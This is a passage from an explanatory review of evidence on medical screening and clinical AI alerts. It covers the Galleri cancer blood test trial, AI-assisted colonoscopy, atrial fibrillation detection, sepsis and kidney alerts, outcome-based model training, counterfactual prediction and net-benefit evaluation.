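Screening found 883 more cancers in the test group, and doctors found 646 fewer in other ways, usually after symptoms. So about 73% of the additional screen-detected cancers would have been diagnosed during the trial anyway. In MASAI, the fall in interval cancers offset only 14% of the additional screen-detected cancers. The blood test seems to find mostly cancers that would soon have been diagnosed without it. That makes large-scale overdiagnosis less likely, but it also leaves less time for earlier diagnosis to help.

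The remaining 237 cancers are either overdiagnosed or would have surfaced after the trial's follow-up ended. Allowing for chance, this excess could be from about 70 to 400. Follow-up lasted a median of 17 months after the third test, and so about 29 months after the second and 41 after the first. If every cancer the test found would eventually have caused symptoms, at a constant rate and after an average of 21 months, about 240 would still have been without symptoms when follow-up ended. That would explain the whole excess without any overdiagnosis. If the average was only 12 months, about 100 would still have been without symptoms, and roughly 150 cancers would have to be overdiagnosed to explain the excess. The trial can't yet distinguish between these possibilities.

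Sasieni and colleagues think overdiagnosis is unlikely, citing research in which patients with positive blood tests survived about as long as other patients with cancers at the same stage. This is useful evidence on whether early-stage cancers detected by the test have the usual early-stage outlook. It is weaker evidence about overdiagnosis, because the patients came from case-control studies, which start with people already diagnosed with cancer. Such studies could have included few harmless cancers that only a blood test would have found.

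### Two readings of the stage IV result

The investigators point out that the results changed over time:

| Screening round | Stage III or IV, test group relative to control | Stage IV, test group relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.19 (0.98 to 1.43) | 0.91 (0.71 to 1.18) |
| Second | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.06) |
| Third | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) |

They think the first round found a backlog of undetected cancers, many already at stage III. Without the test, some of these would have been diagnosed at stage IV, and others at stage III after the trial ended. Later rounds, they argue, better show how an established programme would perform. They also stress that 225 people in the test group were diagnosed after an emergency, compared with 286 in the control group. In NHS-Galleri's announcement, the oncologist Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders,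 calls the fall in stage IV cancers "clinically meaningful" because patients diagnosed at that stage usually have a much worse outlook.

This argument has some merit. Before the trial's results came out, Sasieni and colleagues wrote in a simulation paper that stage is better for showing that screening works than for showing that it doesn't. A patient can benefit from being diagnosed at stage III instead of stage IV, or with a smaller tumour within the same stage, but the trial's main outcome counts neither.

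But the later rounds can't be judged separately from the first. If the test only brought some stage III diagnoses forward, the test group would have more of them in the first round and fewer afterwards, and the low ratios for stages III and IV in later rounds would be no evidence of benefit. The stage IV figures are harder to explain this way, because stage IV cancers did not rise in the first round. They are still only suggestive, because the overall reduction was 14%, with a confidence interval for the ratio that reaches 1.00, meaning no difference. Swanton's "greater than 20% reduction" describes only the second and third rounds. The trial's rules also allowed no formal test of secondary outcomes once the main one had failed, so the researchers present these intervals as descriptive.

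Stage at diagnosis also leaves out whether the cancer spreads later. If the test finds a stage III cancer that spreads to the liver a year later despite treatment, the patient never counts as a stage IV case. Webb and colleagues would prefer a measure that includes cancers that spread after diagnosis, because it would follow deaths more closely. But that measure depends on how carefully doctors monitor their patients.

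Critics have focused on the main outcome. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Grail multicancer early detection test* that the verdict in an editorial published alongside the trial was "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening. Anthony Letai, director of the US National Cancer Institute, called multi-cancer tests a "great ideal" but said the data did not support widespread use, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026). He warned that using imperfect tests across a large population could cause harm.

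Even a successful result would have been hard to interpret, because a large fall in late-stage cancers would not have meant an equally large fall in deaths. The earlier modelling study *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* simulated three annual rounds of such a test, assuming that it could detect cancers one to two years before their usual diagnosis. In the simulations, late-stage cancers fell by 6% to 23% over three years, but five-year cancer mortality fell by only 6% to 9%.

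The investigators plan to repeat the main analysis with another 12 months of data. If the excess of stage III cancers came from lead time, the control group should begin to catch up, because nobody in the test group is having further trial tests. The investigators will also compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final blood sample, although the trial was too small to detect a modest difference reliably.

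The control group's stored blood may be more informative. Neal and colleagues suggest testing it later to study the test's accuracy over a longer period. Testing it would also identify people who would have tested positive in the first round but whose doctors never knew. Researchers could compare them with the people who received a positive first result, counting from the day each person gave blood so that lead time would not affect the comparison. After many years, the group that received its results should still have more diagnosed cancers if the test overdiagnoses people, and fewer deaths if early detection saves lives.

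## Does the same gap appear in polyps, heart rhythm, sepsis and hospital alerts?

Cancer screening trials take years to show whether deaths fell. Hospital patients who deteriorate often do so within days, so a trial of an alert can show within three months whether fewer people died. Deaths fell in a few trials outside cancer screening. More often, better detection made no clear difference to patients, and in two American hospitals more patients died when their doctors received alerts.

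### Polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths on its lining. Doctors mainly want to remove adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video as the doctor works and marks anything that looks like a polyp, whether or not the growth would ever have become dangerous. Trials usually judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

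*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a statement by the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, gives pooled results from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| Detection rate for advanced lesions | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| Detection rate for polyps that can't become cancer | 34.0% | 28.8% |
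| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Advanced adenomas are large or have more abnormal cells, and are the most likely to become cancer. About 18% of the adenomas that doctors found without AI were advanced. Of the additional ones they found with AI, only about 5% were advanced, a rough figure based on rounded numbers from two overlapping sets of trials. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also notes that much of the gain consists of diminutive adenomas (5 mm or less).

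Unlike mammography, colonoscopy can prevent cancer, because the doctor can remove a polyp before it becomes cancerous. Fewer bowel cancers would therefore be a real benefit, and removing harmless polyps couldn't produce it. None of the 44 trials measured this, so researchers simulated ten years of follow-up for 100,000 people in their sixties. In the simulation, AI reduced bowel cancers from 82 to 71 and deaths from 15 to 13 for every 10,000 patients. It also put 635 more of them under surveillance, so they had to return for further colonoscopies. That is about 58 more people under surveillance for each cancer prevented and more than 300 for each death prevented.

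Even these small benefits depend on the assumption that a link between adenoma detection and later cancer, taken from an observational study of doctors, also holds when AI raises detection. *Current Status and Future Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* cites a study in which each additional percentage point of adenoma detection was associated with 3% fewer cancers after colonoscopy. If the eight points that AI adds worked the same way, these cancers would fall by about 22%. But a doctor who finds many adenomas may also be more careful in other ways, for example by spotting flat lesions or removing polyps completely. Software that mostly helps doctors find more tiny polyps could raise their detection rates without making them more careful in these ways.

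Three expert bodies reviewed much the same evidence and reached different conclusions. The BMJ guideline *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, March 2025) made a weak recommendation against routine use, because the benefits were small and uncertain while many patients would need more colonoscopies. Its panel included three patients. The European society's panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour. The majority thought most well-informed patients would accept more surveillance for a small chance of avoiding cancer. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way, according to Physician's Weekly's *AGA finds no clear evidence for or against AI assisted colonoscopy* (2025).

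Shahnaz Sultan, who helped write both the BMJ and AGA guidelines, said in a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025) that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" and that doctors need it to find the difficult ones. The AGA also says experts should reconsider how soon patients return after a colonoscopy as AI finds more polyps. If doctors stopped recalling people for a few tiny polyps, AI would impose a smaller burden, which its modest benefit could more easily justify.

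### Heart rhythm

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that often causes no symptoms. People who have it are five times as likely to have a stroke. Anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) greatly reduce that risk, so finding more cases ought to prevent strokes.

The LOOP study in Denmark tested this with about the most thorough detection possible, an implanted recorder that monitored the heart continuously for a median of more than three years. Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021), in *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had at least one other risk factor for stroke, and assigned a quarter of them to have the recorder. An episode counted as atrial fibrillation if it lasted at least six minutes and cardiologists confirmed it. The trial team then recommended anticoagulants. These are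 the results after a median of more than five years, with the deaths taken from the American Heart Association's *LOOP Study Data Summary Slide* (2021):

| | Recorder | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started anticoagulants | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke or other arterial clot | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Died from any cause | 11.2% | 11.3% |

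For every 1,000 people assigned to the recorder, there were 196 more diagnoses, 11 fewer strokes or clots and 9 more major bleeds. Chance could explain the differences in strokes and bleeding, but the trial doesn't rule out a benefit from screening. The hazard ratio for stroke was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.05), and the trial was designed to detect a 35% reduction, so it could easily have missed a real reduction of 20%. The stroke rates in the two groups also began to diverge only after the first two or three years.

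Still, diagnosing nearly three times as many people brought less benefit than hoped, probably because the recorder picked up a milder condition than the one doctors were used to treating. Only 6% of the people in the recorder group ever had an episode longer than 24 hours, according to *Age and Sex Specific Prevalence of Clinical and Screen-Detected Atrial Fibrillation*, and short episodes seem to carry a lower risk. *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, a later analysis of the trial, found that few of the strokes came from clots in the heart, the kind that treating atrial fibrillation prevents.

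A much cruder test than LOOP's may have done more good. *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021) compares LOOP with the Swedish STROKESTOP trial, which randomised 28,768 people aged 75 or 76. Screening participants recorded their heartbeat twice a day for two weeks with a hand-held device. Only 51% of those invited took part and about 3% of participants tested positive, yet the invited group had slightly better outcomes after several years. Occasional recordings tend to miss people whose episodes are rare and brief, which may have been an advantage. The Swedish team also offered anticoagulants to people with known atrial fibrillation who weren't taking them, so some of the benefit may not have come from detecting new cases.

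Newer devices have made detection easier. In the EQUAL trial of the Apple Watch, published in 2026, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the people who wore the watch and 2.3% of the others. HMP Global Learning Network's *Smartwatch screening detects more atrial fibrillation high risk US adults* notes that evidence of a clinical benefit is still needed. In GUARD-AF, a US trial of nearly 12,000 people, screening with a patch worn for 14 days raised the share diagnosed from 3.3% to 5.0%, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that screening has not yet been shown to reduce strokes. The British SAFER programme, which Mant, Dymond and Williams describe in *SAFER*, includes a trial designed to measure strokes and deaths.

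### The baby's heartbeat during labour

Many maternity units monitor the baby's heart rate continuously during labour, but this has not improved babies' outcomes as much as doctors hoped. Brocklehurst (2016), in *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, thought the most likely reason was that the traces are hard to read. If so, software that reads them correctly should help.

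The INFANT trial tested such software at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland, as Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017) describe in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*. All the women had continuous monitoring, and a randomly chosen half also had the software, which colour-coded worrying patterns and alerted staff. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* reports that, among 46,042 women, the software made no significant difference to deaths and serious illness among the babies, or to the children's development at age two.

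The software may have failed because it read the traces the same way staff did. It measured features that midwives and doctors already look for, such as dips in the heart rate and their timing relative to contractions. *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* cites a review that compares this kind of system to adding a "second evaluator with similar instructions". The software's standard was a guideline's description of a worrying trace, not what later happened to the baby.

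Critics of the trial object that the same staff cared for both groups. Working with the software might have taught them to read traces better without it, which would have hidden a benefit. This is possible, but there may have been little benefit to hide. In a commentary on the trial, Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017) note that in earlier studies, continuous monitoring reduced seizures in newborns compared with listening to the heartbeat at intervals, but made no clear difference to other measures of death and illness and led to more operative deliveries. If the trace is a poor guide to which babies need help, reading it more accurately won't save many of them.

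### Kidney-injury alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in kidney function. About 15% of hospital patients have it, and doctors record it in fewer than half of those cases. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software checked for a set rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear from the blood. For a random half of the 6,030 patients, doctors who opened the patient's record saw a pop-up warning with a link for ordering tests.

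Doctors recorded kidney injury in 70.0% of patients with alerts and 63.0% of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%. But 21.3% of patients with alerts got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without. More than three-quarters of the injuries never went beyond the mildest of three stages, and about 70% lasted less than two days. Doctors also had no proven treatment for the condition.

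At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of those without (8.6%). Wilson and colleagues checked whether extra fluids, drugs or too many other alerts could explain the deaths, and found that none did. They suggest that alerts might distract doctors from more important work or lead them to act unnecessarily.

These deaths may still be a chance finding. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died both with and without alerts. The higher death rate with alerts at two hospitals therefore has to be weighed against the lower rate with alerts at the other four, where the relative risk was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.06). However, patients without alerts at the two hospitals died at the same rate as similar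 patients had two years earlier, so an unusually low death rate in the control group does not explain the difference. The trial had enrolled patients without their consent on the assumption that an alert could do little harm, which Wilson and colleagues conclude was wrong.

Alerts looked better in non-randomised studies, which are weaker evidence, than in randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, while three randomised trials had less favourable results. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* and found that alerts did not reduce deaths, though fewer kidney injuries got worse.

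### Sepsis

Treatment for sepsis is urgent, so an early warning could save lives. But as described earlier, one commercial sepsis model did no better than guessing when researchers left out predictions made after doctors had begun to act. A model like that can score well without giving staff any new information. False alarms are another problem. The emergency physician Karin Molander told Scientific American that doctors were turning off some programs' alerts "without even acknowledging" them.

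Studies that compare deaths before and after a hospital introduces an alert can mislead, because deaths may already have been falling. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined records of 718,000 patients at four groups of English hospitals. The odds of death had fallen by 5% to 12%. After adjustment for existing trends, the fall was significant at two of the three groups that had introduced sepsis screening.

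The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia provides better evidence, although it tested a simple rule rather than AI. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) describes software that sent an alert if a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure, and confusion or drowsiness. All 45 wards began in a silent mode, which recorded alerts without showing them to staff. Every two months, five more wards switched to visible alerts, in random order. Nurses and doctors had to acknowledge the alerts, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that staff had training in how to respond.

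The researchers reported that visible alerts reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days by 15% (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The raw death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without, according to Critical Care Reviews. The reported benefit appears only after statistical adjustment, and Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for never discussing this.

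The raw comparison isn't fair either. Wards switched to visible alerts one after another, so patients with visible alerts came mostly from later months, during the Covid-19 pandemic. They were more likely to have Covid-19 on admission (11.8% against 5.2%) and to have a weakened immune system (22.7% against 15.8%). Equal death rates among sicker patients could well mean that the alerts saved lives.

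The size of the effect is harder to believe. The researchers estimated that screening prevented one death for every 206 patients, which would be about 143 deaths among the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts. Within 12 hours of an alert, staff ordered intravenous fluids for 14.4% of patients whose alerts were visible and 6.8% of those whose alerts were silent, a difference of about 330 patients. About 370 more patients received new antibiotics when alerts were visible. If additional treatment explained the whole benefit, the alerts would have prevented roughly one death for every two or three additional patients treated. Some patients may have benefited from earlier treatment or closer attention, which these figures don't capture. Even so, the true reduction is probably smaller than 15%.

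Some other outcomes were worse with visible alerts. After adjustment, patients had 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment, and 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria.

### An alert from the electrocardiogram

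*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that predicts a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The developers trained the model on an outcome, patients' survival, rather than on doctors' diagnoses. The trial included 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. For a random half, the software warned doctors when a patient's predicted risk was above a set threshold, which about 10% of patients exceeded.

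Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). This result is important because trials of medical AI rarely set out to measure deaths. Topol had just reviewed 88 randomised trials in *When medical AI is lifesaving* and found none with mortality as its main outcome.

The fall in deaths occurred mainly among high-risk patients, as we would expect if the alerts caused it. These patients also received more intensive care in the alert group. But the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, against 2.4% in the control group, or roughly 2 deaths against 19 if the groups were about the same size. A 93% reduction is far more than extra monitoring would plausibly achieve, so chance probably exaggerated the effect.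 Lin and colleagues say they don't yet know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths, and several of them could benefit financially from the software.

A similar system did not have the same success, although it may have been accurate. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a trial published in 2025, tested software that looks for hearts that are pumping weakly. Doctors can confirm weak pumping with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. They ordered one for 17.1% of patients in the AI group and 17.3% in the control group, so the software didn't lead to more scans. Deaths were also about the same (4.3% against 4.5%).

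### When an alert helps

An alert can help a patient only if someone acts differently because of it. Let c be the share of alerts that change a patient's treatment. Among those patients, let p be the share who would otherwise have died, had a stroke or suffered whatever the alert is meant to prevent. If the change in treatment prevents a share r of these events and does equally serious harm to a share h of the patients, then

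net benefit per alert = c × (p × r − h).

Accuracy mainly affects p. A highly accurate alert can still fail because staff already know about the problem, as probably happened in INFANT, or because they don't respond, as in the trial of weak hearts. In both cases c is close to zero. The kidney alerts changed treatment, but nobody had a treatment that worked, so r was small and any harm could outweigh the benefit.

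In LOOP, doctors had an effective drug and most patients took it, but few of the additional people diagnosed were about to have a stroke. For every 1,000 people assigned to the recorder, 165 more started anticoagulants, 11 fewer had a stroke or clot, and 9 more had a major bleed. Taken at face value, these differences put p × r at about 7% over five years and h at about 5%, although a bleed and a stroke are not equally bad. In the simulation, AI colonoscopy prevented 11 cancers by finding adenomas in about 800 more patients, so p × r was even lower, at about 1.4% over ten years.

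The alerts that seem to have worked mostly concerned events days or weeks away in high-risk patients. Heart attacks are more urgent, and doctors can treat many of them by opening the blocked artery. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of 43,234 patients in which AI-read ECGs alerted doctors to severe heart attacks. The median time from arrival to opening the artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. That is also a surrogate endpoint, but a faster procedure is much more directly connected to a better outcome than a tiny polyp is to a death from cancer.

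An alert doesn't seem to need to tell staff something new in order to work. The sepsis rule in SCREEN used signs that nurses had already recorded. It may have worked because the alerts went to both nurses and doctors, who had to acknowledge them and knew what to do next. The kidney alert, by contrast, often revealed an injury that doctors would have missed, but it gave no advice about the particular patient.

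Wilson later led a trial of more specific kidney alerts, which MDedge describes in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022). The alerts warned doctors about drugs that could worsen a patient's kidney injury, and the trial included more than 5,000 patients taking such drugs. Doctors stopped the drugs more often, but clinical outcomes improved only in a subgroup of patients. Giving doctors a specific action to take raised c, but stopping the drugs apparently wasn't effective enough to help most patients.

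## Can a model be trained and scored on what happens to patients?

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train more medical AI on what happens to patients, as the developers of the Taiwanese ECG system did. In a 2026 position paper, they argue that the field neglects "real treatment outcomes", meaning records that pair a patient's treatment with what happened afterwards. Training on outcomes would avoid some of the faults of diagnostic labels, but nearly everyone diagnosed with cancer gets treatment, so the records rarely show what would have happened without it.

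### The proposal

Kaul and Khurshid looked at the training data of 20 medical models, most of them large language models. The language models learned from web pages, journal articles, clinical guidelines and exam questions, and some also learned from real scans and doctors' notes. Only four models, all fairly small, were trained on treatments paired with outcomes. These four process sequences of events from health records instead of language.

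Tests of these models also rarely use patient outcomes. Among 4,609 published evaluations of language models in medicine, 789 nominally dealt with treatment, and 702 of those scored the answers against guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable tests of treatment knowledge based on real outcomes.

Agreement with doctors can be a poor guide to accuracy. OpenAI's HealthBench reports that the company's GPT-4.1 model agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other when grading answers to health questions. For the 5,105 cases that asked whether an answer was factually accurate, Kaul and Khurshid calculated that GPT-4.1 could have been right 66% of the time and the doctors 88%, or GPT-4.1 100% and the doctors 79%. The data fit both possibilities because nobody knows the correct answers.

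They recommend training models more on long-term patient records, testing them against the results of randomised trials, and estimating how much each improvement in diagnosis helps patients. In colonoscopy, for example, they would want software to find polyps that grow fast enough to matter but are not so aggressive that the patient will die anyway.

### Labels that record outcomes

For a detection system, an outcome label would record what later happened to the patient instead of whether a biopsy found cancer. A developer could label each mammogram by whether the woman had advanced breast cancer within ten years, or whether she died of breast cancer. A harmless tumour would then no longer count as a positive, but neither would a dangerous tumour that treatment cured.

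Under active surveillance, doctors hold off treating until the disease progresses, so treatment affects the progression label less. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence in identifying progression of prostate cancer* (Liu, Woon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies of AI that detects or predicts such progression. The studies included 4,622 men, of whom 1,022 progressed. Results were promising but varied, with AUCs mostly between 0.65 and 0.95, and five of the studies had fewer than 100 patients.

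"Progression" in these studies meant a higher grade on a later biopsy or after surgery, or a worrying change on an MRI scan, so a pathologist or radiologist still assigns the label. A tumour can seem to progress because the first biopsy missed its most abnormal part, and a man whose tumour really has progressed may die of something else first. These labels are closer to an outcome than a single biopsy is, but a model that predicts them perfectly could still flag harmless cancers.

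Few patients with other early cancers go untreated. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites an American study of 85,982 patients with DCIS, of whom 1,650 (1.9%) had neither surgery nor radiotherapy.

### When treatment hides the danger

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with a fast-growing lesion and 1,000 with a slow-growing one. Doctors recognise the fast-growing kind as dangerous and treat nearly all of it:

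| | Fast-growing lesion | Slow-growing lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without treatment | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of death with treatment | 4% | 5% |
| Patients treated | 950 | 100 |
| Deaths among treated patients | 38 | 5 |
| Deaths among untreated patients | 30 | 90 |
| Risk of death in the records | 6.8% | 9.5% |

A model that learned these records perfectly would rate slow-growing lesions as more dangerous than fast-growing ones. If the hospital then stopped treating patients with a predicted risk below 8%, deaths among the 1,000 patients with fast-growing lesions would rise from 68 to 600. As with diagnostic labels, more records of the same kind would not correct this error.

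*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a 1990s project to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. One model predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another algorithm, trained on the same data, associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where most did well. If a hospital had used the predictions to send low-risk patients home, it would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

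Models in current use have a milder form of the problem. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who should take statins. Its developers did not account for people in their data who started statins during the ten years of follow-up, so a patient may appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug.

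Leaving treated patients out of the data doesn't solve this, because untreated patients differ from treated ones. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke. For one woman, it predicts a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 8% if she doesn't. The drugs almost certainly don't raise her risk; people who take them have usually had high blood pressure for some time. A model trained only on people who don't take the drugs would also predict a risk of about 8% for her.

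The same difficulty affects DCIS. *Ductal Carcinoma in Situ* explains that the untreated patients in past studies were mostly people whose doctors had mistaken DCIS for something benign, or older patients who could not have surgery for other reasons. It cites an American study of 1,286 untreated patients, in which the ten-year risk of invasive cancer in the same breast was 17.6% for high-grade DCIS. *Unresected screen-detected ductal carcinoma in situ*, which followed 311 women in England who had no surgery within six months of diagnosis, put that risk at 36%. It is hard to say which figure applies to women who would normally have surgery.

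### Predicting what would happen without treatment

The earlier formula for benefit includes E[Y₀ | x], the average outcome without early treatment among patients with characteristics x. If the outcome is death from the disease, this is the risk of dying of it without early treatment. Statisticians call it a counterfactual prediction because, for most patients, it describes something that didn't happen.

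*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) sets out three assumptions under which researchers can estimate this risk from ordinary records. Consistency means that the outcomes of untreated patients show what "no treatment" would lead to. It fails if some hospitals monitor their untreated patients closely and others send them home. Exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treated and the untreated would have had the same risk without treatment. It fails if doctors avoid operating on frail patients and the records don't include frailty. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated.

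If all three hold, researchers can weight each untreated patient by 1 / P(untreated | x), which gives more weight to the kinds of patient who are rarely left untreated. Suppose there are 100 fit and 100 frail patients. Doctors leave 5 of the fit patients untreated, and 2 of them die of the disease. They leave 50 of the frail patients untreated, and 10 die of the disease (others die of something else first). The unweighted death rate from the disease among untreated patients is 12 of 55, or 22%. Weighting makes each untreated fit patient represent 20 people and each untreated frail patient represent 2, so the estimate is (2 × 20 + 10 × 2) / 200, or 30%. This estimate is correct for the whole group if fitness was the only thing that affected both the doctors' decisions and the risk.

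The test data need the same correction. Boyer and colleagues simulated two models, one that ignored treatment and one that used weights to predict outcomes without treatment. The model that ignored treatment had a lower average squared error when scored on what actually happened (2.9 against 5.5), so a developer using this ordinary score would have picked it. But its error was much higher than the weighted model's when both were scored on what would have happened without treatment (3.6 against 1.0).

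The method gave less clear results on real data. Boyer and colleagues used it to predict the risk of heart attack and stroke that 4,149 Americans would face without statins. As expected, the weighted model did slightly worse on the ordinary score and slightly better on all the corrected ones. But its AUC differed noticeably between the three corrections, at 0.73, 0.75 and 0.78. The three AUCs should agree if the researchers have correctly modelled both who gets treatment and who falls ill. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses another correction, which estimates how long each person who started statins would have gone without illness if they hadn't started them.

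Early cancer is a harder case than statins because so few patients go untreated. In the American DCIS data, each untreated patient would have to represent about 52 patients on average, and many more in groups where treatment is almost universal. The estimate would then depend on a few unusual patients. If surgeons operate on every patient with a certain kind of tumour, positivity fails, and weighting cannot estimate what would happen to those patients without surgery.

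Randomised trials solve much of this problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, used trial data to build a model that predicts who benefits from a treatment. It examines biopsy slides and clinical data from men having radiotherapy, and picks out those who should also have hormone therapy, which has unpleasant side effects. The researchers tested it on 1,594 men from a trial that had randomly assigned them to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy:

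| | Share of men | Cancer spread within 15 years, with hormone therapy | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts benefit | 34% | 4.0% | 14.4% |
| Model predicts little or no benefit | 66% | 6.9% | 7.4% |

This is good evidence that AI can use tissue to learn something about treatment benefit. It is not conclusive, since the model did not clearly identify men who lived longer because of hormone therapy, and several of the researchers work for Artera, the company developing the model. The training data were also weaker than the test data, because they came from one trial in which every man had hormone therapy and another in which none did, so the comparison was not randomised. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* describes AI models of this kind as promising but not fully ready for use, partly because researchers often build them from trials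 designed for other purposes.

All these men already had a diagnosis. To train a detection model in the same way, developers would need the scans and outcomes from a trial that randomly assigned people to early detection or to none.

### An accurate model that does harm

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only those with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose 100 patients have each kind:

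| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months with radiotherapy | 70 | 50 |
| Alive at six months without it | 65 | 20 |

The model correctly predicts survival of 70% in one group and 50% in the other, and the hospital stops treating the second group. Thirty more patients die within six months. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.75, because the gap in survival between the groups has widened. A hospital that checked only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

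A model that helps patients can appear to be failing. Suppose nobody takes a certain drug, and a model divides people into two equal groups, with heart attack risks of 30% and 10%. If doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group and that group's heart attack rate falls to 15%, the model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it has either changed no one's treatment or changed only treatments that make no difference. Their proofs cover a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. This is enough to show that stable accuracy doesn't prove a model is safe.

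Self-fulfilling predictions can also prevent doctors from noticing that treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies patients a heart-lung machine if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in this group, none of them will get the machine, so nobody will find out whether a newer version of the machine could save them.

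### Calibration and net benefit

Calibration matters because doctors act on the size of a risk, which the AUC doesn't measure. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then appear to have a risk below 1%.

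Net benefit combines accuracy with the consequences of acting on a prediction. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the formula

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · p/(1 − p),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of people, and p is the lowest risk at which someone would want the next step, such as a biopsy. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, is accepting four unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. He therefore counts an unnecessary biopsy as a quarter as bad as a missed cancer, and p/(1 − p) is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

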